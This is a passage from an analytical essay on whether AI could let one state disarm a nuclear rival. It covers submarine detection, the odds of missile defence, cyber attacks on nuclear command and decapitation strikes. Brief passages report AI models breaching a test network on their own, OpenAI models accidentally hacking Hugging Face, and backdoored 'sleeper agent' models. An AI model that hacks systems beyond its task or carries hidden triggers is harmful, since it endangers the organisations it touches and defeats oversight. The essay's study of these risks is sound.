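Stefanick expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain able to retaliate for at least 20 years, and Sanchez thinks a serious threat to them is highly unlikely in the coming decades. But Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) warn in *Transparent Oceans?* that submarines may be unable to counter new detection technologies, and *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argues that widespread sensors and data analysis could expose them.

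Part of Stefanick's case assumes that sensors and software will improve at a similar pace on both sides, so that each can use them to protect its own submarines. Pimpale objects that AI might put one side many years ahead, which would break this assumption. He estimates that a state with such a lead could build a useful surveillance system in two to four years, while its rival would need at least five to seven years to bring a new class of submarine into service. The rival could respond sooner by sending its existing boats deeper, slowing them down or using decoys.

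Pimpale agrees that no single sensor would be enough, so his estimate depends on combining several. If three methods each had a 60 per cent chance of finding a submarine, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would find it 94 per cent of the time. But radar and laser detection can both fail when a submarine is deep, so combining them would help much less than this calculation suggests.

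China's Transparent Ocean programme aims to use AI to combine data from sensors on the seabed, buoys, aircraft and satellites. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* reports that Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time during an exercise in August 2025. Horowitz says the full system is still at the research and prototype stage.

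Stefanick's discussion of AI is probably the most dated part of his paper, because the Pentagon cleared the text for release in early 2024. He found that neural networks, the software behind modern AI, became less reliable when a submarine's signal was faint compared with the background. Newer models may do better, but they cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor. The case that submarines would survive is therefore stronger where it rests on depth, distance and noise than where it assumes that the defender has equally good technology.

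### Which fleets are most exposed?

North Korea and Pakistan have no operational missile submarines, so an attacker facing either country could ignore this problem. Britain is more exposed than most because it normally has only one at sea. A search with a 95 per cent chance of finding each submarine would have only a 77 per cent chance of finding all five in a group of five. Small fleets are therefore more exposed even if their submarines are just as quiet. India and France, with three and four submarines, have a similar weakness.

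Russia and China keep their missile submarines closer to home, where the attacker has less sea to search. Some of that sea is shallow. The Yellow Sea, one of the areas China may use, is at most 140 metres deep, so a submarine there cannot dive below the 200-metre limit of laser detection, although cloud and murky water would often hide it. According to Horowitz, the Chinese navy's documents describe its crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to American surveillance. But a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were too quiet for the United States to be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun.

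In its home waters, the defender can also hunt the attack submarines that are looking for its missile submarines. Suppose China would take 30 days on average to find an American attack submarine, and the American submarine would take 60 days to find its target. China would then find the American submarine first two times out of three. Using 20 attack submarines against Russia and China would take up 40 per cent of the American fleet of about 50, and the United States would need them elsewhere in a war over Taiwan.

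American missile submarines are the hardest to find. They patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, and Stefanick estimates that searching that area would take about ten times as long as searching Russian or Chinese home waters. China would need sensors across whole oceans, while the United States would start with a much smaller area to search.

An attacker might accept missing one submarine if it could stop most of that submarine's missiles. Pimpale suggests keeping weapons in orbit that could strike a submarine within minutes of its first launch, limiting it to one or two missiles. Each missile can carry several warheads, so the attacker would still need to defend against the warheads from those missiles.

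## Could missile defence stop the weapons that survive?

If a first strike missed one submarine or a few mobile launchers, the attacker would have to stop their missiles in flight. The United States has spent more than $400 billion on this problem since 1957. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) concludes that none of the systems developed has proved effective against a realistic attack with intercontinental missiles. The study deals only with North Korea, whose missiles are fewer and simpler than Russia's or China's.

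### Three chances to stop a missile

A missile fired from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. The defender can try to stop it in any of three phases of its flight.

| Phase | Length | What the defender aims at | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3–5 minutes | A whole missile with a bright exhaust | Getting there in time |
| Midcourse | 20–30 minutes | A warhead coasting through space | Telling the warhead from decoys |
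| Terminal | Less than a minute | A warhead falling through the atmosphere | Each site protects only a small area |

The midcourse phase gives the defender the most time, but space has no air to slow down lighter objects, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can build balloons that look like the warhead to radar and infrared sensors, or hide the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like the decoys. The American interceptor carries a "kill vehicle" that steers itself into the target. Its sensors detect the objects as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

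A defender that cannot tell warheads from decoys has to shoot at all of them. If one missile released a warhead and nine convincing balloons, firing four interceptors at each object would use 40 of the 44 the United States has. The attacker can also blind the radars. A one-megaton warhead exploding 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and the large radars that track incoming missiles could not follow anything inside or behind it.

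Boost-phase defence avoids most of these decoys because the missile has not released them yet, but the interceptor has to start close to the missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* estimates that an interceptor would have only about 100 to 200 seconds to reach a North Korean missile. The lower figure applies to the Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel missile that burns out quickly. To protect the whole of the United States, a defender would have to hit it within 145 seconds of launch, and would need about 45 of those seconds to detect it and work out its course. An interceptor with a top speed of 5 kilometres a second would cover less than 500 kilometres in the remaining 100 seconds or so.

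A North Korean missile heading for Boston would also fly north over China, away from any American ships or drones in the Sea of Japan. The American Physical Society found no safe position from which an interceptor on a ship or drone could catch a Hwasong-18 launched from the north of the country in time to save Boston. Missiles deep inside Russia or China would be even harder to reach than those in North Korea, which is small and has a long coast.

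In the terminal phase, air resistance strips away light decoys, but only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes. Interceptors therefore have to be launched from near the target, so one site can protect a city or a military base but not a whole region.

### Eleven hits in 20 tests

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only existing system that defends the continental United States against intercontinental missiles. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California, which cost about $70 million each. By the American Physical Society's count, it has destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, or 55 per cent. Space4Peace's *Hubble, bubble, toil, and trouble* cites a rate of 57 per cent from the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. The two figures probably differ only because the groups count one or two tests differently.

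The tests were much easier than a real attack would be. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and a successful test in December 2023 used an intermediate-range one. In every successful test, the testers chose a time of day when the sun would light up the target against a dark sky. When they included decoys, they made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to look for the difference. No test up to 2021 included the more complex countermeasures a capable opponent would use. The testers have fired two interceptors at one target only once, and have never tried to stop several missiles at the same time.

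The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has criticised delays and reduced goals in testing. It also found that the computer models used to fill gaps in the testing were based on optimistic assumptions, and that the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, had developed its own models of enemy missiles without having the Defense Intelligence Agency validate them.

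In 2021 the Pentagon's testing office judged that the simulations were still not good enough to estimate how effective the system would be, but in a 2024 report it concluded that the system had shown it could defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Missile Defense Agency had cited the office's favourable findings when it rejected an earlier version of the physicists' study. The system may well stop one or two basic North Korean missiles. Russia and China have worked on countermeasures for decades, so the system's record is weak evidence of how it would perform against missiles that survived a strike on either country.

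The planned replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, will carry several kill vehicles. The Pentagon expects to spend $18 billion on 31 interceptors, including 10 for testing, or more than half a billion dollars each. Novelly (2026) reports in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that the interceptor passed two tests after motor problems had delayed it by 18 months.

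### Could 44 interceptors stop 11 warheads?

Suppose all 44 interceptors work as well as they have in tests, so that each has a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If the defender fires four at one warhead, and each shot is independent of the others, the chance that all four miss is:

0.45⁴ ≈ 0.04

Four shots would therefore stop a warhead about 96 per cent of the time. At that rate the defender has enough interceptors for 11 warheads, and its chance of stopping all 11 is:

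(1 − 0.45⁴)¹¹ ≈ 0.63

So the defender would have a 37 per cent chance of being hit at least once, and a twelfth warhead would face no defence. If the defender instead fired two interceptors at each of 22 warheads, four or five would probably get through.

Even this calculation is too optimistic, because a design fault or a good decoy could make all four shots miss together. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the decoys fool every interceptor, the defender has at most a 90 per cent chance of stopping the attack, however many interceptors it fires.

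Twenty tests are also too few to establish the hit rate. Eleven hits would be just about consistent with a true rate as low as one in three or as high as three in four. The chance of stopping all 11 warheads would be 9 per cent at the lower rate and 96 per cent at the higher. A leader deciding whether to launch a disarming strike would not know where in that range the true chance lay.

### Interceptors in orbit

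Interceptors in orbit can pass over any missile base, including those deep inside Russia and China. But in low orbit they cannot stay over one place, so most of them are always out of range. The American Physical Society estimates how many the United States would need to have one within reach of each North Korean missile.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors fired almost automatically | With 30 seconds to decide |
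|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel (Hwasong-15) | 400 | 500 |
| 10 liquid-fuel | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel (Hwasong-18) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuel | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures are minimums because they allow only one interceptor per missile, which means every interceptor would have to hit, and because they leave Alaska and the northern parts of the United States undefended. The solid-fuel missile is harder to stop because it burns for about 170 seconds instead of 289. A state that switched to faster-burning missiles could therefore force its rival to quadruple the size of its constellation, even if the number of missiles stayed the same.

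The defender would do somewhat better if the missiles came from widely separated places, because different interceptors would be in range of each. It would also do better if launches were more than about 200 seconds apart, because new satellites would have moved into position. After an attack, a lagging state might struggle to launch all its surviving missiles at once.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, similarly estimate that a constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. They conclude that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

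### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against missile attacks of every kind, from any country. The programme, now called Golden Dome, has since adopted more modest priorities. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September 2026 that it would concentrate on attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on American leaders. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon plans to link existing defences by 2028 and add newer technologies, such as lasers, by 2035. The administration had originally promised the shield within three years.

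Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system matching Trump's original order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and probably different systems. The Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its design.

Most of the CBO's total comes from interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that the CBO assumed 7,800 of them, at $22 million each, to deal with ten missiles at once. Thin air at that altitude would drag each interceptor down after about five years, so the United States would have to build roughly 30,000 over two decades. The CBO thought Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have. Without the orbiting interceptors, the cost would fall to $448 billion.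 Defense One reports that Guetlein told Congress he would not put them into production if they proved unaffordable.

Testing is at an early stage. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed ground tests for the orbiting interceptors. These tests included running the engines and passing data from sensors. Flight tests will begin in 2027. The first large tests of the wider system mainly checked its software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

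China may be further ahead with weapons in orbit. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) relays a Reuters report that in October 2026 a Chinese satellite fired a weapon at a missile launched from Earth. It is unclear whether the test succeeded. Such a weapon might also be able to destroy other satellites, including American interceptors.

Golden Dome also lacks secure funding. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that Guetlein warned the effort would probably end without extra money. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators made deep cuts to a $17 billion request in a draft bill in November. A leading state may therefore need years of political support as well as better AI to build a working shield.

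### What did the Iranian attacks show?

Israel's defences, which supporters of missile defence often cite as a success, have let some Iranian missiles through. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and about half failed on their own. The American Physical Society estimates that Israel and its partners intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. Iran fired more than 500 in June 2025, and Israeli officials reported a success rate of about 86 per cent. At that rate, about three out of 20 nuclear missiles would get through.

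The defenders also used up interceptors quickly. In 12 days in June 2025, the United States reportedly fired more than 100 THAAD interceptors, perhaps a quarter of its stock. THAAD is an army system that protects bases and cities against shorter-range missiles. In August 2026, after further Iranian attacks, experts warned in Defense One that the United States had too few interceptors to deter a war with China. A nuclear-armed state could exploit such shortages by firing cheap conventional missiles before its nuclear ones.

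These results do not apply to intercontinental missiles. The Iranian missiles flew about 1,000 kilometres at around 3 kilometres a second, while an intercontinental warhead travels ten times as far at more than 7 kilometres a second. Several of Israel's defences intercept missiles inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are useless. The defenders also had warning of the April 2024 attack, because Iran had announced it.

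A system built for shorter-range missiles can sometimes work against longer-range ones. In November 2020, an American warship near Hawaii destroyed an intercontinental-range target with an interceptor designed for slower missiles. But the Government Accountability Office noted that the conditions were highly favourable, and the ship had to move to a better position first.

### What could AI change?

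AI could help tell warheads from decoys. A warhead and an empty balloon may cool, tumble and reflect radar differently, and software could compare the two over many minutes using several sensors. In 2012 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended a system that would watch the objects for longer with better radars and combine the results. A state with a large AI lead could probably distinguish warheads from decoys far better than the United States does now.

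Laura Grego, a physicist who co-chaired the American Physical Society study, is among the best-known sceptics. Her study emphasises that the attacker controls what the sensors see. The attacker can give every decoy a different shape, coating and spin, so that the software has no standard appearance to look for. It could also test balloon decoys indoors, hidden from foreign sensors, so the defender's software might have no data on them until the attack. AI might be more useful for stealing the designs in advance, because a defender that knew exactly how the decoys worked could train its software on copies.

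Even good software would leave a serious risk. If it mistook 5 per cent of warheads for decoys, and the defender fired only at objects identified as warheads, the chance of stopping all 11 would be only 57 per cent, even if every interceptor hit its target.

Faster software could also make boost-phase defence cheaper. Taking 30 seconds to decide whether to fire more than doubles the constellation of interceptors needed against solid-fuel missiles, so a system that identified a launch a few seconds sooner might reduce the number needed by thousands. The study suggests that machine learning could help with this, though nobody has worked out by how much. Firing without human approval would be dangerous, however, because interceptors that missed a North Korean missile would come down in China or Russia, whose governments might think they were under attack.

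Cheaper production would probably make the biggest difference. At the CBO's price of $22 million each, Pimpale's constellation of 100,000 interceptors would cost $2.2 trillion to build, plus $440 billion a year to replace satellites as they fell out of orbit. If AI cut the price by 90 per cent, the constellation would cost $220 billion plus $44 billion a year. Pimpale is right that a superpower such as the United States could fit this within its defence budget, if AI delivered the full saving. Cheaper rockets alone would not be enough, because launch makes up less than 5 per cent of the cost in the CBO's estimate.

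By the American Physical Society's figures, 100,000 interceptors could engage about 60 solid-fuel missiles launched together from one area, or 30 if the defender fired two at each. That might be enough to stop the missiles left after a successful first strike, but it would not stop an attack by most of Russia's or China's force. Each extra missile launched from the same area would require another 1,600 interceptors, costing about $3.5 billion even at the reduced price. Adding a missile would still cost the lagging state less than countering it would cost the defender, though a country as poor as North Korea might not be able to afford many more.

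The leading state could also mass-produce interceptors for the terminal phase, where balloons do not work. Suppose it wanted to protect 50 cities against 20 surviving warheads. Every city would need enough interceptors to stop all 20, because the lagging state could aim them all at one city. At four shots per warhead, the leading state would need 4,000 interceptors. They would cost $40 billion at an illustrative price of $10 million each, or $4 billion if AI made them ten times cheaper.

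Terminal defence of a few dozen cities may therefore be a better use of cheap production than a shield in orbit, at least against a small number of warheads. But nobody has tested THAAD against an intercontinental warhead, and the system would need a much faster interceptor to stop one. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere could blind its sensors, and the lagging state could aim at a town without interceptors.

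### Ways around the shield

A lagging state can deliver its warheads without ballistic missiles. To get around American missile defences, Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. President Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had successfully tested both. Other options include gliders that manoeuvre on the way to the target, weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit, and short-range missiles fired from ships near the coast.

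Many of these weapons are slow. Speed matters less for retaliation than for a first strike, because a weapon that arrives three days after an attack can still destroy a city. But a slow weapon gives the leading state more time to find it. If the Poseidon drone travelled at 100 km/h, it would take more than three days to cross 8,000 kilometres of ocean, and at that speed it would probably be much noisier than a missile submarine on patrol.

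Cruise missiles fly low, so ground radars detect them late, but aircraft can shoot them down once they are spotted. None of the 30 or so that Iran launched in April 2024 reached Israel. Defending the whole American coastline would be much harder, though large numbers of cheap sensors and interceptors could make it easier.

A state could avoid missile defence by smuggling a warhead and hiding it in a ship's cargo or in a building near its target years before a war. It would then have to trust a small team abroad with a nuclear weapon, keep in touch with them after an attack, and accept that the team's discovery might start the war it was trying to prevent. A hidden bomb also deters only if the leading state believes it exists, and announcing it would prompt a search.

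## Could cyber operations stop a retaliatory order from getting through?

An attacker could try to break the lagging state's nuclear command and control instead of finding every weapon. Missiles that survive a first strike do no harm if their crews never receive an order to fire. Hackers have damaged machinery on isolated networks, and AI is making such work much cheaper, but there is no public record of one state shutting down another's nuclear command network. Cyber operations look more useful for delaying a response by minutes than for preventing it.

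### Where an attacker could interfere

| Target | What the attacker wants | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Sensors miss the attack | Satellites and radars work on different principles |
| The picture leaders see | Displays look normal, or show something false | Officers can check directly with the sensor stations |
| The order | Crews never receive it, or do not trust it | Several separate links, by cable, radio, satellite and aircraft |
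| The weapon | The missile fails to launch or misses | Isolated computers that outsiders can rarely reach |

In *Hacking the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Andrew Futter distinguishes attacks that disable nuclear weapons from attacks that might cause someone to use them. An attacker trying to stop retaliation wants to disable the weapons without accidentally provoking a launch.

Duplicate links make a retaliatory order much harder to block. Suppose a state can send its order over five links, and the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of cutting each one. If the links have nothing in common, the chance of cutting all five is only 33 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of cutting all five, the attacker would need a 99 per cent chance against each. But if all five use the same faulty software, an attacker who finds the flaw could cut them all.

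Two American accidents show how backups work. In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on live warning displays as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations and knew within minutes that no missiles were coming. A hacker hiding a real attack would have to deceive the crews at those stations too. In October 2010, a badly fitted circuit card cut launch crews in Wyoming off from 50 missiles for most of an hour. The Air Force said it could still have launched them from an aircraft.

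Having many missiles gives less protection against sabotage than against bombs, because missiles of one type run the same software. A flaw planted at the factory could disable every missile of that type. But it would have to stay hidden through years of maintenance and test flights, and then work when the order to launch came.

### Old computers and known weaknesses

In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that a network coordinating American nuclear forces ran on a 1970s IBM computer with eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force had replaced the disks by 2019. Such equipment has few connections for a hacker to use, but its makers may have stopped fixing its software decades ago, so its age probably protects it only while it stays isolated. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*, many civilian infrastructure systems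 also rely on antiquated software, and new AI models make them more vulnerable.

Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) that modernisation could make American nuclear command more vulnerable, because each new function adds code and connections. He would rather the armed forces asked for fewer functions. He also worries about satellites and networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, because an enemy that attacked one to gain an advantage in a conventional war might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

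Official audits give some idea of how many weaknesses there might be. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the GAO reported that military testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. A two-person team got into one weapon system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. That audit covered weapons of all kinds, but a 2022 GAO audit of nuclear weapons found that the agency responsible for American warheads had not fully adopted basic practices for managing cyber risk.

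Russia, China and North Korea publish nothing comparable. Their systems may be worse than the American ones, but an attacker would have to find the flaws for itself.

### Centrifuges and test missiles

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-documented case of sabotage by software. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It reached the isolated control network at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably on a USB drive, and changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke. While it did this, it sent the operators normal readings.

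David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Some of those would have broken without Stuxnet. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence for a serious delay was weak, since Iran's enrichment capacity kept growing. The attackers apparently wanted slow damage that looked like bad engineering, so Stuxnet does not show the most that sabotage could achieve. But destroying one in nine of a rival's missiles would be nowhere near enough to disarm it. Stuxnet also took years to prepare, and Israel had reportedly rehearsed the attack on centrifuges of the same type.

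The evidence from North Korea is weaker. In March 2017, David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* that three years earlier President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests. They noted that the intermediate-range Musudan missile had failed in 88 per cent of its tests, against 13 per cent for the Soviet missile it was based on.

The Musudan's failures may have had nothing to do with sabotage. The 88 per cent failure rate comes from about eight launches, only one of which clearly succeeded. North Korea was testing a new design in a hurry, and if each launch had a 70 per cent chance of failing without sabotage, there would be about a one in four chance of at least seven failures in eight launches. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on North Korea's missiles, pointed out that most of the country's other launches in the period had worked.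 Sanger and Broad themselves acknowledged that manufacturing errors and incompetence could explain many failures. In 2017 North Korea switched to a different engine and successfully tested its first intercontinental missiles, so if the United States did sabotage the Musudan, it gained a year or two at most.

### What AI could do by the end of 2026

AI models can now find and exploit software flaws that nobody knew about. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, did this in every major operating system and web browser.

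The best measured result against a whole network appears in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier tests and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra success at about $168. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

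Twelve successes in 12 attempts are statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent. The test was also easier than attacking a military target. No security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more internal access than the institute had intended. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, though a government attacking a rival would presumably operate without them too.

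Industrial equipment is a closer comparison for the computers that control weapons. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. The best three produced a successful plan in about 90 per cent of attempts, and the best foreign model that anyone can download did so in 36 per cent. The models did not have to gather the information themselves or carry out the attacks.

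The hardest parts of attacking a nuclear command network are probably getting a detailed description of it and getting inside. A frontier model needs far more computing power than an old machine at a missile base has, so it would have to write the malicious program in advance. Someone would then have to get the program in, perhaps through a spy or a supplier. AI could cut years from the programming, but the attacker would still depend on human agents and good intelligence.

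It is less clear whether attackers or defenders gain more. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that attackers do, because AI can find flaws in command systems within hours, while defenders still have to test and install each repair. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August that there was only "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the companies also said AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. The same article says OpenAI models accidentally hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, so the danger extends beyond simulations.

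A defender has the source code and can search it for flaws before an attacker sees it. But if a military system has 100 serious flaws, and the lagging state's AI finds 90 and engineers fix them, an attacker with better AI may still find one of the other ten. The leading state would have the advantage for as long as repairs were slow, and armed forces cannot casually update software that controls nuclear weapons.

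### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's tests of its unreleased models had turned up flaws in cryptographic methods now used to secure internet traffic. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself and not in any particular program, so they have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the American standards agency. Those standards rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

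Nothing published links these weaknesses to nuclear systems. Three days earlier, the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, had told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. By law, such systems include military command and control, but the notice does not mention nuclear weapons. The nearest thing to a link is a former official's remark, quoted in Raw Story's *NSA 'red alert' sets off mass freakout over 'nuclear secrets' threat* (2026), that encryption guards everything from bank accounts to nuclear secrets, but he gave no evidence about any particular system.

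Weak encryption would mainly help an attacker read or forge messages. It would not help them cut a cable or jam a radio. American launch crews check orders against sealed codes they already hold, so forging an order would take more than breaking internet encryption. A forged software update might be a greater danger. The NSA warned that the cryptography a device uses to check its own software can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that some equipment may need replacing.

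Other AI findings have so far been less useful to attackers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes July attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that Anthropic's models also found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, but that outside cryptographers considered it impractical.

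A leading state that knew how to exploit such a weakness would have an advantage until its rival changed systems. The two companies expect to finish changing theirs in the first half of 2027. A nuclear-armed state with old hardware could take years longer, although it can read the public standards and now knows it should hurry.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

The main objection to relying on a cyberattack is that the attacker could not know in advance whether it would work:

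1. The attacker can test its program only on a copy of the rival's network, which may be inaccurate.
2. It has to gain access months or years early and stay hidden. Meanwhile the lagging state's technicians may replace a computer or change a setting, and unknowingly break the attack.
3. In a crisis, the lagging state may switch to backup links and wartime procedures that the attacker has never seen in use.
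4. If the lagging state finds the intruder, it may be unable to tell spying from preparation for a nuclear strike.
5. The attacker therefore learns whether the operation has worked only after it has committed itself to war.

Published nuclear policies make the fourth step particularly dangerous. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 and Russia's 2020 statement of nuclear policy both say that a non-nuclear attack that disrupts nuclear forces could be grounds for nuclear use. Fear of a first strike can also make a state quicker to fire. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that undiscovered intrusions are dangerous too, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised.

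Better AI would help most with the early steps, building a more accurate copy of the network and writing programs that adapt when something changes. It could not show the attacker how commanders would behave if their screens went blank as a war was starting. The attacker would also find it hard to use its access for blackmail without revealing that access.

### Buying a few minutes

Supporters of counterforce can reply that a cyberattack only has to delay the lagging state's response until other weapons arrive.

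Suppose a missile from a submarine near the coast takes 15 minutes to reach its target. The lagging state needs 4 minutes to detect it and alert its leaders, 5 to decide, and 4 to send the order and launch. That leaves 2 minutes to spare, so a 3-minute delay would mean its missiles were still in their silos when the strike arrived. If the attacking missile took 30 minutes, the attacker would need to cause a delay of more than 17 minutes.

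Other kinds of war offer some support for this reply. Israel reportedly blinded Syrian air defences electronically during its 2007 raid on the reactor at Al Kibar. In February 2022 Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine. A Ukrainian official at first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the army had mostly relied on other links. Ukraine's command survived the attack and kept fighting.

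The reply is strongest for weapons that have to leave before the attack lands, such as silo missiles, bombers on the ground and mobile launchers still in their garrisons. Submarines at sea and launchers in hiding can wait for hours or days, which may give technicians time to restore a link. Some states have also arranged for retaliation to go ahead if the leadership stops communicating. If satellites and radars failed in the same minute during a crisis, leaders might take that as a sign of attack.

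An attacker might gain more by listening to the network than by breaking it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy suggested AI could help hack the systems that states use to track and communicate with their own submarines. If the hack revealed the submarines' locations, it would remove the hardest part of the search. The attacker would then want those systems to keep working until the last moment.

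### Does buying foreign technology make a state more exposed?

A state that buys equipment abroad is more exposed to the supplier's government and to anyone else who can buy and study the same equipment. Iran used German industrial controllers at Natanz, so Stuxnet's developers could obtain identical ones and look for flaws.

Suppliers can also tamper with what they sell. In 2020 the *Washington Post* revealed that American and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. Its customers included India and Pakistan, but never the Soviet Union or China. In September 2024 Israel blew up thousands of pagers almost simultaneously, having filled them with explosives and sold them to the Lebanese group Hezbollah. Hezbollah had adopted pagers because it thought Israel could track its mobile phones.

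Building everything at home is difficult even for large states. *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), a report from the Royal United Services Institute in London, identified at least 450 types of foreign-made component in 27 Russian military systems used in Ukraine. These were conventional weapons, and Russia may choose parts for its nuclear forces more carefully. The United States has the same problem with software. In 2020 Russian hackers used a tampered update from the company SolarWinds to enter business networks at the agency that looks after American warheads, although officials said the intrusion did not reach its essential national security work.

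A state that rents a foreign AI model over the internet can lose access overnight and may reveal secrets through its queries. It can avoid both problems by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers, but the model's developers could have trained it to misbehave in response to a hidden signal. Researchers at Anthropic built such models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) and found that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Russia and North Korea might face this risk with Chinese models, but the United States could exploit it only if American agents had tampered with the model or learned the signal.

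The danger is greatest if a state lets AI interpret warnings or advise on launches. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that states are already integrating AI into nuclear systems without the safety and security frameworks they need. A lagging state can keep AI out of those jobs and use it only to search its own code for flaws. The state can also give its crews couriers, field telephones and printed codes as a last resort. These are too slow for launch on warning, but they would suit launchers and submarines that can wait, and a remote hacker could not disable them.

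## Would killing the leaders disable the deterrent?

Couriers and printed codes are useful only if somebody with the authority to order retaliation is alive to use them. Decapitation means killing or isolating a state's leaders to paralyse it. It appeals to planners because very few people control even the largest arsenals. An attacker would have to destroy hundreds of launchers to disarm Russia by force, but as far as outsiders know, only three Russian officials have the briefcases that transmit a launch order.

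### What would have to go right?

The attacker has to know where the leaders will be when its weapons arrive, which may be hours after the last sighting. It has to hit everyone who could order retaliation at almost the same moment, because survivors will scatter or give the order. The command system also has to stop working once the leaders are dead. Better intelligence helps the attacker find the leaders and time the strike, but it achieves little if they have already arranged for retaliation to go ahead after their deaths.

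Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of killing any one person. If only the president can order a launch, the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of success. If any of five people in different places can order one, the chance of killing them all falls to 59 per cent, and with ten people it is 35 per cent. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If all ten people meet in one building, a single strike might kill them all.

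### The killing of Ali Khamenei

Iran's leaders were meeting in one compound when Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, reports that the CIA had tracked Ali Khamenei for months and learned that senior officials would meet at a site in central Tehran that Saturday morning and that Khamenei would be there. The United States and Israel had planned to attack at night but changed the time, as a source also told Fortune (2026).

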